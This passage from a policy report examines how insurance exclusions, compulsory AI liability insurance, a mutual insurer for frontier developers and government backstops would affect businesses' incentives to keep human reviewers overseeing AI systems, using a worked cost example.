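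New exclusions could give businesses a reason to keep human oversight, depending on the wording. CSIS reports that in July 2026 Verisk confirmed it was working on exclusions for agentic AI. If the new wording excluded only actions that no person had approved, it would be the first ISO form on AI under which human approval affected coverage. If it excluded any system capable of acting alone, approval would make as little difference as it does under the generative AI forms.

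### Compulsory insurance and government backstops

A law requiring firms to insure their AI would stop them from going uninsured and would help cover harm that a firm is too poor to pay for. Firms could still choose the least demanding of the competing insurers, unless the law also set minimum conditions. Insurers would also have to offer the cover, or the requirement would in effect ban firms from using AI.

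Compulsory insurance also does little to preserve human oversight if the firm is rarely liable. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, argue that insurance alone won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If the firm's contracts or the law protect it from claims, its insurer expects to pay almost nothing and has no reason to ask how people supervise the AI.

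The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI developers buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This is the best-known proposal, and it could give insurers a say in how developers test and supervise their models. It would not directly affect whether businesses that use those models keep human oversight.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a 2026 paper by Dattani and two AIUC colleagues, proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI developers. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so each developer's money would help pay for the others' accidents. The insurer would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If every leading developer had to join, none could escape a demand for more human oversight by switching insurers. However, the members might agree on weak standards that suited all of them.

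A government backstop, which pays catastrophe losses that insurers cannot, could weaken insurers' interest in human review. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms using one model, a shared fault cost the insurer $102 million without reviewers and $42.6 million with them. If the government paid everything above $40 million, the insurer would owe $40 million either way. Since the reviewers' wrong overrides added $600 per firm to claims in a normal year, the insurer would be better off without reviewers.

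The point at which the government starts to pay therefore matters. CSIS favours a system like the one for American nuclear plants, in which each operator's own insurance pays first, then the industry collectively, then the government. It describes a version from Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover before an industry fund takes over. At that level, the insurer in the example would still pay the whole $102 million, so it would still have a reason to want reviewers who can catch the fault.
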